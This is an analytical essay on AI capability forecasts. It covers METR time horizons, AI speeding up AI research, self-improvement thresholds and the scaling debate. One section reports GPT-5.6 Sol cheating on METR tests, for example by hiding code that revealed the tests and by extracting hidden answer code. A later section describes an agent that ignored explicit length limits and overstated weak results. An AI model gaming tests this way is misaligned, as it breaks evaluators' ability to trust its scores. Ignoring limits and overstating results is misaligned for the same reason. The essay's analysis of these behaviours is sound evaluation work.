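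The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. Since May, it has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" means that the model had reached the limit of what the tests could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

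The 80% horizon has more room, because a model that usually succeeds can still fail more than 20% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the 80% figure is therefore the more trustworthy of the two, and it is the one that shows the 2026 projection was too slow.

Cheating caused a different problem. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

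Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work because little data was left once METR dropped the suspect runs. The other two treatments also have problems. Counting cheating as failure probably underrates a model, since it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, and counting cheating as success rewards a model for breaking the test. METR did not stand by any of the three numbers, and added that the prompts in its own scaffolding may affect how often models cheat.

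Sol's result is a reason to be careful with every long time horizon, including the newest. An agent that will take any route to a passing score is more likely to find one as its skills grow, so the scores of models with the longest horizons need the most checking. By September, METR was relying less on one large collection of tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five demanding tasks over ten business days, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

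### Tidy tasks and real work

Bengio and colleagues caution that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and that METR's tasks are tidier than real software work, which involves incomplete information, limited resources and other people.

The first caveat is right, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, makes it more strongly in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability at all and covers only software. He is correct on both points, although how much an 80% success rate limits an agent depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes in time. If a programmer can test an agent's code in ten minutes, the agent is worth using even if it fails one time in five. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for payments to suppliers, because the money would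 be gone before anyone noticed a mistake.

In *Against the METR graph*, the essayist Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself had published: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also considers the group of human testers far too small and too closely connected to METR to represent programmers in general.

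The effect of a bad human baseline depends on the kind of error. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Correcting the error would delay each date in a forecast by one doubling time. METR thinks its times are too long for an expert who knows the project, because its testers came to each task fresh, like a new employee or a freelancer. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they would change the doubling time, and the estimated times for the longest tasks could contain such errors. Witkin's objection is therefore strongest for the longest horizons, which are the most dramatic results.

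The bigger problem is that the tasks are tidy. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automated tests scored it. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

By November 2026 AI companies had published data on the agents their own researchers use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed real research tasks without help.

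| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real jobs, and agents failed more than half of those that take two to four hours, even though the best model at the time had a time horizon of a week on METR's tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

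From the same data, and similar data from Google, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Both are shorter than the 25 to 30 minutes that the 2026 edition took from tests of a 2025 model. Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate real ability by a factor of 30 to 40 and that the gap is widening.

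Part of that gap comes from whose working time is being estimated. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know their own projects, and METR's to newcomers, who by some estimates need up to ten times as long. A task that takes an expert two to four hours could then take a newcomer 20 to 40, which is close to METR's result for Astra. This explains the gap fairly well at 50% success, but not the factor of 30 or 40 at 80%. Naam's argument is stronger there, and the most likely cause is that real assignments of any length contain obstacles that a designer would remove from a test.

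Naam's claim that real-world progress is slow is less well supported. In October, agents completed a larger share of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had of its two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the 2026 edition assumed. Naam looked at the 80% horizon from June to October, which grew much more slowly. Both can be true, as they were for Opus 4.5, if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

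Agents are also tested outside programming, on ordinary computer work with windows, menus and forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks, at about 40 minutes per task in simulation, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain in speed is larger than the gain in accuracy, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. An agent that fails more than a quarter of its tasks needs supervision, so these scores support the report's caution about reliability more than the excitement about week-long tasks.

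### Projects that take days

The 2026 report's "cannot" list includes "Independently executing multi-day projects". The entry doesn't specify a success rate, field or standard of quality, and whether AI can complete such projects depends on all three.

Evidence against the entry appeared almost immediately. The METR essay describes agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a very large game to a new platform, all of which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected and than the agents' measured horizons seemed to allow. The essay concludes that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. METR's November result is consistent with this.

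The essay calls these projects "very well-specified", which explains much of their success. A C compiler has a published standard and many existing programs to test it on, so an agent can check its progress hundreds of times a day. A port is even easier to check because the original shows what the new version should do. These checks turn a project of several weeks into a long series of short repairs, and it matters less if the agent forgets what it did on the first day. Somebody still had to choose the project, set up the tests and decide when the result was good enough, so "independently" describes only the agent's work after it started.

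METR's new tests also cover work that has no such checker. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff are demanding judges of evaluations and may reject a design for reasons that would not matter elsewhere, but that is unlikely to explain why models that can finish a week of programming produced no useful designs.

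The multi-day entry is *overtaken* for software projects with a clear specification and a way to test the result. It is *borne out* so far for projects in which the worker has to decide what is worth doing or whether the finished work is any good. Most multi-day projects in an ordinary office mix the two, and an agent can already do large parts of them if a person makes the decisions in between.

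## AI systems speeding up AI research

Automating AI research would affect forecasts more than automating other multi-day work, because developers could use the results to improve the AI that does the research. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give this as their example of how progress could "accelerate dramatically" before 2030.

### The feedback argument

The argument has four steps:

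1. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, such as writing and testing the code that trains models.
2. Researchers therefore find better training methods sooner.
3. Developers use those methods to build more capable models from the same compute.
4. The new models do more of the research, or do it better, and the cycle repeats.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. An explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each round of improvement could be smaller than the last.

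Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how large the gains must be for progress to keep speeding up on its own. By one simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They then consider how much faster researchers would find new improvements if efficiency were 1% higher, with the same number of researchers and chips. If the speedup is exactly 1%, efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate. If it is smaller, growth slows down, and if it is larger, growth speeds up without any extra people or chips, which the paper calls a self-sustaining acceleration.

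Small differences around 1% have large effects. At 0.8%, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. At 1.2%, each takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling then took a year, infinitely many more would follow within seven years. That is impossible, so the figure would have to fall at some point, but AI could improve a great deal first.

The figure is *s* + *c* × *r*. Here *s* is the effect of existing methods on the search for new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because the easiest discoveries come first. The product *c* × *r* is the feedback through AI, where *c* is how much a model's abilities improve with better methods and *r* is how much those abilities speed up research. Suppose *s* and *c* are both 0.5. If *r* is 0.6, the total is 0.8 and growth slows down, even though AI is helping with the research at every step.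 With the same *s* and *c*, growth speeds up only if *r* is above 1.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that if each advance that speeds up AI research also helps to bring about the next, "decades of progress could happen in years". That condition is not sufficient, because progress can still slow down when it is met, as it does when the total is 0.8.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If one improvement led to 0.8 times as much improvement in the next development cycle, 0.64 times as much in the one after, and so on, the total would level off at five times the original gain. If the number were above 1, the gains would keep growing. AI research could pass this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also progress rapidly without passing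 it. Rising test scores or time horizons therefore can't show by themselves whether it has passed the threshold.

### What could damp the feedback

Research needs several things at once, and better AI supplies only some of them.

Bengio and colleagues note that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. The January 2025 edition explains that this is partly because some methods show their full effect only at large scale. Small, quick experiments can miss that effect, and large ones are slow. Experiments also use scarce chips.

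A ten-week project might involve four weeks of writing code, four of waiting for experiments and two of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. A researcher could run several projects at once, but that takes more chips. How much compute limits research depends on whether good judgement can replace experiments. Writing code faster would only use up the compute sooner, but a model that could predict which nine out of ten ideas would fail would save most of it.

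Vague goals are another obstacle. AI research doesn't come with a precise target and a program that marks the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents may lack the "taste" to work without them. People may also need to check what AI produces before they build on it, and the 2026 edition lists how much human oversight is required as a major uncertainty. Data could also run short, although there is evidence that most better methods get more out of the same data, which would ease the shortage.

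Some of these limits could loosen over time. If more capable AI raises economic output, companies will have more money for chips and data, which adds a further feedback loop. That loop is slow because it depends on building power plants and chip factories.

### From four sentences to a main scenario

Bengio's interim report of May 2024 covered the subject in four sentences at the end of the capabilities chapter. It said that companies "might" use general-purpose AI to automate and accelerate AI research, and that language models already helped with programming, writing prompts and choosing training data. It also said the effect would become harder to predict as the systems improved.

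In January 2025, Bengio dropped the earlier "might" and wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to speed up its own development, including the design of AI chips, and that prototypes had begun to propose research ideas. One system had matched typical human teams in AI engineering competitions. According to the chapter's key points, the effect on the pace of progress "has received little study". In his note on OpenAI's o3 model, Bengio wrote that the results made it more important to understand how developers' use of AI affects the speed of further development.

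The February 2026 edition treats AI systems speeding up AI research as the main way progress could accelerate. It discusses this in the summary, in the section on bottlenecks, among the gaps in the evidence and in the most optimistic of its four scenarios for 2030. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought joined the writing group for this edition. Cunningham and colleagues name his 2023 work as one of the foundations of the economics of the subject.

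In this edition, attention to the question has grown much more than the evidence. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence "mixed" and cite one benchmark and one small survey.

### Two hours and eight hours

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published the benchmark, RE-Bench, in 2024. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, which agents and human experts work on under the same time limits. A program scores the results. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report had already covered RE-Bench, explaining that engineering takes up more time than any other part of AI research.

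A chart in the January 2025 edition shows that AI agents scored higher than people when both had two hours or less to work on a set of tasks, and people scored higher when both had eight hours for the same tasks. The 2026 edition describes this result slightly inaccurately, saying that agents perform better than people at two-hour tasks but have lower success rates at eight-hour ones.

In RE-Bench, agents got results quickly but made less use of additional time, while people kept improving. This differs from METR's time horizon, which is about agents failing at longer tasks. A company could get a lot of use out of such an agent by giving it many short jobs and having a person decide what to do next.

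The agents also dated from 2024, so the evidence was already old when the 2026 edition described it in the present tense. The eight-hour result is *overtaken* for engineering that a program can score. By the summer of 2026, AI developers and researchers had reported agents beating skilled people at speeding up the training of a small language model and at training a stronger model with the help of a weaker one. These reports did not repeat RE-Bench, and some come from companies that sell AI tools, but they agree with the longer time horizons that METR measured.

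### Six years of progress in two

METR (2025) ran the survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, with the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had very good records at predicting events in general. METR asked for the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

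Effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. METR's definition relies on how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' economic value, because performance is hard to compare between very different models.

| Median probability | 8 AI experts | 10 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

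The 18% is therefore the superforecasters' estimate, while the experts' median hardly moved. The 2026 edition gives both of the first two figures and then says that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% if AI beats people on month-long projects. A reader could take that for a combined figure, or conclude that the experts had lowered theirs.

The table shows that the two groups would mostly agree if AI reached that level, which METR considers one of the survey's main findings. The 2026 edition leaves out another result that suggests why the experts' estimate stayed so low. When METR asked the experts to suppose that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought the threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts apparently thought that AI could do well on month-long projects and still be far from able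 to replace researchers.

The survey also gives reasons to doubt RE-Bench, the benchmark that Bengio and colleagues cite alongside it. Both groups said they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, since many already expected such scores by 2027. One participant pointed out that the benchmark had few tasks and that developers would train for the test. Another thought it did not test novelty or open-ended planning, which probably matter most for speeding up research.

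The survey is weak evidence about the probability itself. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one changed answer could move it noticeably. METR warns that the experts don't represent the field, that participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and that some may have understood the question differently.

The question also requires a larger speedup than it seems to. At the growth rates in the January 2025 edition, compute grows 4-fold each year and methods become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 12-fold each year, or about 3 million-fold in six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold each year. If compute kept growing 4-fold each year, methods would have to become more than 400 times as efficient each year, instead of 3 times. The participants thought improvements after pre-training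 were the most likely to speed up, but some of them probably had a smaller speedup in mind.

The forecast is unresolved, but a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so the acceleration would need to start very soon. The superforecasters' 8% now looks closer to the truth than the experts' 20%.

### What the companies report

Most of the new evidence in 2026 came from AI companies measuring themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This shows how much programming at Anthropic has changed, but it is a poor measure of research speed because writing code is only part of the work.

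In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. The rise may also overstate the underlying change. If many kinds of work were just below the standard for "leads" in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all above it.

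Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not imply a dramatic acceleration. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Still, the 1.35 estimate fits Anthropic's own finding, also from September, that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration. The forecasting survey asked about a larger, threefold acceleration.

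OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

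The companies don't always describe their results consistently. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' abilities and safety tests doesn't mention this.

### Agents with an open research question

None of these measures show whether AI can do the part of research that has no checkable answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent received each paper's central question, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

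The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

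Kirgis and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and internet access. The agent did all the engineering without help. Its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The logs show that the agent proposed ideas much like the original authors' but rejected them based on results from small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. It asked other AI systems dozens of times to review its drafts. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agent responded by adding caveats. It spent less than half of the money it had for running the model, and it ignored explicit limits on paper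 length.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffolding, nearly all of the failures recurred, so it is unlikely that a single model or piece of software caused them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The team includes Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, but also staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The unspent budget and the broken length limits also don't depend on anyone's judgment of quality. Stronger models have appeared since, and testing them could give different results.

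This experiment gives the clearest support for the 2026 edition's warning about vague goals. AI may be improving quickly at what Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" abilities, such as raising a measurable score, and much more slowly at "broad" ones. Narrow improvement can still speed up AI research a lot, because much of the field consists of raising scores. But people would still choose the questions and judge the answers, and their time is limited. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because a thorough review took an expert days.

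Others expect the gap to close soon. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) describes a September paper by more than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Such trends are mostly based on tasks with a clear measure of success, so the date is more plausible for engineering projects than for the sort of question that Opus 4.8 failed to answer. If the date is right for both, AI would meet the condition in METR's survey only a few months before the survey's deadline.

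### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to put numbers on their condition, measuring AI abilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9%. Over ten points, 9% compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, and 15% to about 4 times. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

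The 9% is based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Programmers badly overestimated this in METR's 2025 trial. If engineers at AI companies still overestimate the benefit, the feedback is weaker than 9% suggests. The 15% is also uncertain because it depends on other quantities that outsiders can only estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call the whole calculation back-of-the-envelope. A result that far below the threshold is reassuring about the present but is little evidence about 2028.

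In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that there was "minimal empirical understanding" of these feedback loops. This is *borne out*, though "minimal" is now slightly too strong. Researchers have since defined the threshold precisely, roughly estimated how far away it is, and tested agents on real research questions. But the estimate relies on self-reported gains, and the test covered two papers. Whether AI research will cause a dramatic acceleration is *unresolved*.

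Companies could narrow the uncertainty without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Anthropic's 26% figure is a first step towards the last measure, but it counts work that Claude leads, much of which may not produce any advance.

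## The dispute over whether scaling is enough

In May 2024 Bengio reported that experts thought general-purpose AI might advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and that they disagreed even about the near future. Developers had improved their models by scaling, which means using more compute and data, and by refining their methods. Most of the disagreement was over whether more of the same would bring rapid progress and fix problems such as false statements, or whether that would take new research breakthroughs.

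Whether scaling is enough affects how fast AI progresses. A company can plan a larger training run years ahead, but it cannot schedule a breakthrough, and major new ideas are rare. Bengio named the Transformer, introduced in 2017, as perhaps the most important recent one. A new idea also has to work with the chips, software and habits that developers already have. If AI needs such an idea to get much further, the wait could last many years.

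### The case for scaling

For this side, Bengio cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), which he wrote with Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 others. They pointed out that GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, while four years later AI systems could write software and give advice on intellectual subjects. Developers had made this progress mostly by training similar networks with far more compute and data. They gave no date for human-level AI, but they saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at that level and thought AI might outperform people in many critical areas "within this decade or the next".

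This argument assumes that the past gains were gains in understanding. If a larger model only stored more examples, further scaling would only add to the store. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known reply in 2023. He described a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. A model that can predict the next word must have followed the clues, he argued, so better prediction eventually requires better understanding. But very few words in a text depend on that kind of deduction, and a model can lower its average error in many easier ways first, for instance by improving its grammar and its knowledge of names.

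People who favour scaling can also point to sceptics' failed predictions. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By the following year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly saying what would happen to the object.

Few people on this side claim that scaling alone is enough. Their view, as summarized in the interim report, is that AI could reach a broadly human level with much more compute "and perhaps moderate conceptual innovations". Allowing for innovations makes the position more realistic but harder to refute, because nobody has said how large an innovation can be and still count as moderate.

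### The case that something is missing

The sceptics in the interim report think deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, lacks causal reasoning, the ability to form abstractions from little data, common sense, and flexible models of how the world works. Bengio cites LeCun, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, and *The Book of Why* (2018) by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie.

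Pearl and Mackenzie distinguish between seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a storm follows on 80% of the days when a barometer falls, but on only 20% of all days. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand still has a 20% chance of a storm. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | barometer falls) is 0.8 but P(storm | do(barometer falls)) is 0.2. A system that has only recorded barometer readings and storms cannot work out the second probability. A million times as many records would only make the first more precise, so scaling doesn't help.

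The usual reply is that language models learn from text written by people who have tested causes by experiment, so a model can read that barometers don't cause storms. Finding the cause of something nobody has explained yet is a harder test, and the interim report left open whether models that seem to reason correctly have identified the causes at all.

LeCun's argument is about how efficiently machines learn. In *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning* (2018), he argued that people and animals learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and can then pick up new skills quickly. His usual example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. She doesn't need to drive off a cliff to learn that it is dangerous, because she can predict what would happen. LeCun calls this ability to predict the consequences of actions a world model.

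LeCun later quantified the argument. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. One objection is that most of what the child sees is repetitive, and that blind children come to understand the world very well with far less input. Another is that developers can train on video, which would still be scaling. LeCun answers that predicting every pixel, including the movement of every leaf, wastes most of a model's resources. He wants models to predict an abstract summary of the scene instead, which requires a different training method.

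Mitchell objects to treating success at narrow tasks as a step towards general intelligence. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she repeats an old joke that, by this logic, the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. The best experimental evidence on this side comes from a 2023 study in which she, Alessandro Palmarini and Arsenii Moskvichev tested GPT-4 on 480 grid puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside" and "same". People solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 33%. The puzzles were easy and GPT-4 was the leading model at the time, so the result is hard to blame on an unfair test.

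### Transformers and long calculations

Another of the sceptics' arguments is about the Transformer itself, and the interim report cites *Faith and Fate* (2023) for it. In that paper, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a standard optimisation problem. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. A smaller model trained on a huge number of worked examples became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen instead of learning the procedure.

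Transformers also have a theoretical limit. Some problems need more consecutive operations than a model's fixed number of layers can do before the next token, however long it is trained. This limits only the answers that a model gives immediately. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a Transformer can, in principle, solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, if it writes down enough intermediate results.

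The remaining difficulty is that errors add up. LeCun has argued that this dooms models that write one token after another. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model would get through 500 steps without a mistake only 0.7% of the time. This assumes the model never corrects itself. If it notices and repairs 95% of its errors, the chance rises to 78%. Reasoning models go back and correct some of their mistakes, and they have produced long computer-checked proofs when a program told them where they went wrong. Without such a program, success depends on how often the model notices its own mistakes.

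### How the wording changed

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026, executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible futures | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | The same | Progress slows or plateaus, continues at current rates, or accelerates dramatically |
| Support for them | Experts "variously support the possibility" of each | "Both expert opinions and available evidence support each" | Each is "plausible" |
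| What scaling might not fix | Reliability and factual accuracy | Unreliability in the physical world and in long computer tasks | – |
| Example of what could slow progress | A need for new breakthroughs | The same, or a failure of the newest kind of scaling | Shortages of data or energy |

The January 2025 wording sounds better supported, but evidence that equally supports slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress doesn't favour any of them. The intended meaning was probably that the evidence was consistent with all three.

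Bengio also changed the list of AI's shortcomings. He removed the inability to form abstractions from little data and added the criticism that models rely partly on memorisation. He also counted OpenAI's o1 as a new kind of scaling. The interim report had treated such techniques as better algorithms, so the new label made o1 a success for scaling instead. This was not unreasonable, since o1 did improve with more compute.

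In the summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues no longer attribute the three futures to groups of experts. They write that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, and as an example of what could slow progress they give a physical shortage rather than a missing idea. This change of emphasis was fair after two years of steady gains, but an official who reads only the summary would not learn that some prominent researchers consider the whole approach inadequate.

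### The page of differing views

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views", where readers might expect to find this dispute. Bengio and the secretariat sought the Expert Advisory Panel's consensus on the text. They sent the panel a near-final version and offered to note any remaining disagreements. Both notes on the page come from one member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

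Seoighe first objected that the tone was "excessively negative". Although the writers said the future was not predetermined, he thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously. In his second note, he asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the flow of information, and on the regulatory options. He thought the lack of material on human rights assessments carried out before developers build and release a system was a significant omission.

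Neither note mentions scaling. Only panel members were offered the chance to add a note, and the people who argue about scaling are mostly researchers, such as those among the writers and senior advisers. The text also described both sides, so a panel member who held either view had little reason to object. The lack of a note on scaling shows that the panel accepted the description of the dispute, but not which side its members favored.

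The two full reports have no such page. In January 2025 Bengio partly addressed the complaint about tone. The opening pages state that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications, and the key findings warn that uncertainty about the future can "evoke fatalism". The report does not credit Seoighe, who stayed on the panel, and the interim report had already said that nothing about AI's future was inevitable. The series moved away from his second request in 2026, when a narrower edition left human rights and fairness largely to other assessments.

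### What "experts disagree" leaves out

The statement that experts disagree would be true whether they were split evenly or 95% of them were on one side. It also doesn't show how firmly they hold their views. A government can decide from the range alone that it needs a plan for very fast progress, but not how much money to take from other plans.

Readers can infer little about the balance of opinion from the choice of sources either. Bengio, who chaired the interim report, co-wrote the paper he cites for scaling with the report's scientific lead and four of its senior advisers. None of the people he cites for the general case against scaling contributed to the report, though Yejin Choi, one of the report's writers, co-wrote *Faith and Fate*. LeCun's address and the book by Pearl and Mackenzie also predate the models in dispute. Companies were investing heavily in scaling, but the interim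 report took no input from them, to avoid conflicts of interest.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. But the question left out "moderate conceptual innovations", so some people who share Bengio's view may also have answered "unlikely". Researchers at AI companies, who are probably more optimistic about scaling, made up a small part of the sample.

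The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a stricter way of reporting disagreement. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. It uses a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

The IPCC's estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, show how stating likelihoods can help readers track a disagreement. In 2013 the lines of evidence disagreed, so the IPCC gave no best estimate and explained why, but it still judged a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C to be likely. By 2021 it had a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, so readers could see how far the disagreement had narrowed. They can't see such a change from the AI safety reports' phrase "slow,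 rapid or extremely rapid", which stayed the same from 2024 to 2025 although o1 had appeared in between.

The comparison is a little unfair, since climate scientists have well-tested physics and long records. The IPCC's guidance also discourages authors from giving probabilities when they have little confidence in a finding. Readers can misunderstand even a defined scale. In a 2009 study by David Budescu and colleagues, volunteers took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean well below 90%. Surveys of AI researchers are also sensitive to wording. In one from 2023, two descriptions of full automation produced median dates about 70 years apart.

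Rating evidence and agreement separately would still have improved the interim report, and it requires no probabilities. In 2024, there was robust evidence and high agreement that larger training runs make models better at predicting text, but limited evidence and low agreement that scaling with moderate innovations would lead to human-level AI. The interim report discussed both claims as part of the same disagreement. Bengio seems to have recognised the problem, because his closing note promised that the next edition would judge more clearly how compelling particular pieces of research were.

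### How both sides read reasoning models

Reasoning models arrived four months after the interim report, but they have not helped to settle the dispute because each side counts them as evidence for its own view.

Supporters of scaling argue that o1 and its successors are still Transformers that predict one token at a time, and that they get better with more compute in training and in use. Sceptics answer that the gains came from a new idea, at a time when the results of larger pre-training runs were disappointing customers. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, called o3 a genuine breakthrough but added that nobody could have got its results by giving GPT-4 more compute. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs. He wrote in 2025 that o3 had accidentally vindicated him, because it does much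 of its best work by writing and running code.

The sceptics are right that larger pre-training runs alone did not produce these gains. But their position in the interim report was that AI might need breakthroughs beyond deep learning. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and a reasoning model is still a deep neural network. Reasoning training looks much more like a "moderate" innovation than a new paradigm, so on the evidence so far it supports Bengio's side more than the sceptics'.

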